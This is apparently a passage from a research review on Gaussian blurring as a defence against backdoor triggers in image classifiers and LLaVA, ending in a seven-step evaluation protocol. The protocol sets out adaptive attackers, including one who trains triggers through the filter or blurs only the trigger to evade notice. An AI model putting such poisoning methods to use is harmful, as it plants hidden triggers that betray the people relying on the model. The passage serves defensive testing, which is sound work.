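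Choosing the blur's σ at random from a bad range can be worse than using a fixed σ. With the default range of PyTorch's image transform, about 21% of images get a σ below 0.5, which is too weak to stop the one-pixel checkerboard. If the attack works below 0.5 and fails above it, an attacker who can resubmit the same image ten times has about a 91% chance of getting through, whereas a fixed σ of 1 would stop all ten attempts. A random filter should draw only from settings that each work on their own.

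### When an attack paper tests a blur

Many of the published figures on smoothing come from papers that introduce an attack and then apply a blur to see whether a defender could have stopped it. These papers often call the blur an adaptive defence, because the defender responds to the attack. This differs from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker responds to the defence.

A 5×5 filter nearly eliminated PASTA's single-patch attack on the ImageNet subset, which shows that the published trigger is vulnerable to blurring. This doesn't show that the filter would stop an attacker who expected it, because PASTA's attacker could have included the filter in training and Liu and colleagues didn't test that version. An attack that survives one window and one σ may also fail against another, just as Li and colleagues' prepared attack failed when images were shrunk beyond the range it was prepared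 for. The low-frequency version of *LADDER* comes closer to an adaptive attack, because it uses frequencies chosen so that the trigger would survive processing.

Abbasi and colleagues ask researchers to test defences against adaptive attacks, and warn that triggers designed to survive transformations can get past defences that act on test images. Testing a Gaussian filter this way takes little more equipment than an ordinary backdoor experiment.

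### A protocol

1. State whether the filter acts on the training images, the test images or both, and how many pixels wide the images are at that moment. If the system resizes images, say whether the blur comes before or after. Give the rule for missing pixels at the border and say whether the software rounds the blurred values.

2. Vary σ and the window size separately. A reasonable grid is σ = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, each with a 3-pixel window, a 5-pixel window and one that extends three σ on either side of the centre. Include stronger filters until clean accuracy falls below what the operator would accept. That limit also sets the range for which the attacker should prepare.

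3. Report clean accuracy, attack success and accuracy on triggered images for every setting. Leave images of the attacker's class out of the attack success rate, and count how often blurred clean images from other classes receive the attacker's label. Run the same triggers on a network without a backdoor as well. In the multimodal study, this comparison showed how much of the attack worked without any poisoning.

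4. Test at least the four attackers in the table below, with the same poisoning budget at first.

| Attacker | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Unprepared | Uses the original trigger |
| Adjusts at test time | Keeps the learned pattern but submits it stronger, sharper or in several copies |
| Uses low frequencies | Trains the network on a broad pattern without knowing the exact filter |
| Trains with the filter | Prepares the trigger for random values of σ from the whole usable range |

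5. Take care with the last attacker. If the attacker blurs whole poisoned images and leaves the clean ones sharp, the network may learn softness itself as the trigger, as the warping backdoor in LLaVA may have done. A data poisoner can avoid this by blurring only the trigger before adding it to a sharp photograph. A model supplier can blur both clean and poisoned images during training, and can also optimise the trigger through the filter.

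6. Report each attack separately, then count how many images at least one of them defeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend this because an attacker can choose the best method for each image, and an average over attacks hides that. Repeat the training too, since one network may learn a trigger better than another. Pang and colleagues averaged over ten backdoored models for each attack and setting. The number of test images also limits what a low rate can show: if none of 500 triggered images succeeds, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

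7. Measure what the preparation costs the attacker. A useful figure is the number of poisoned images needed for 90% attack success, first without a filter and then with the filter and a prepared trigger. Give the size of the change to the image and any loss of clean accuracy alongside it, because both affect whether someone notices the attack. Computing time belongs in the report but deserves less weight. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues say the same of a day on a cluster of graphics processors. If the filter raises the number of poisoned images from 20 to 2,000, however, it may put the attack beyond an insider who can slip only a few pictures into a dataset.
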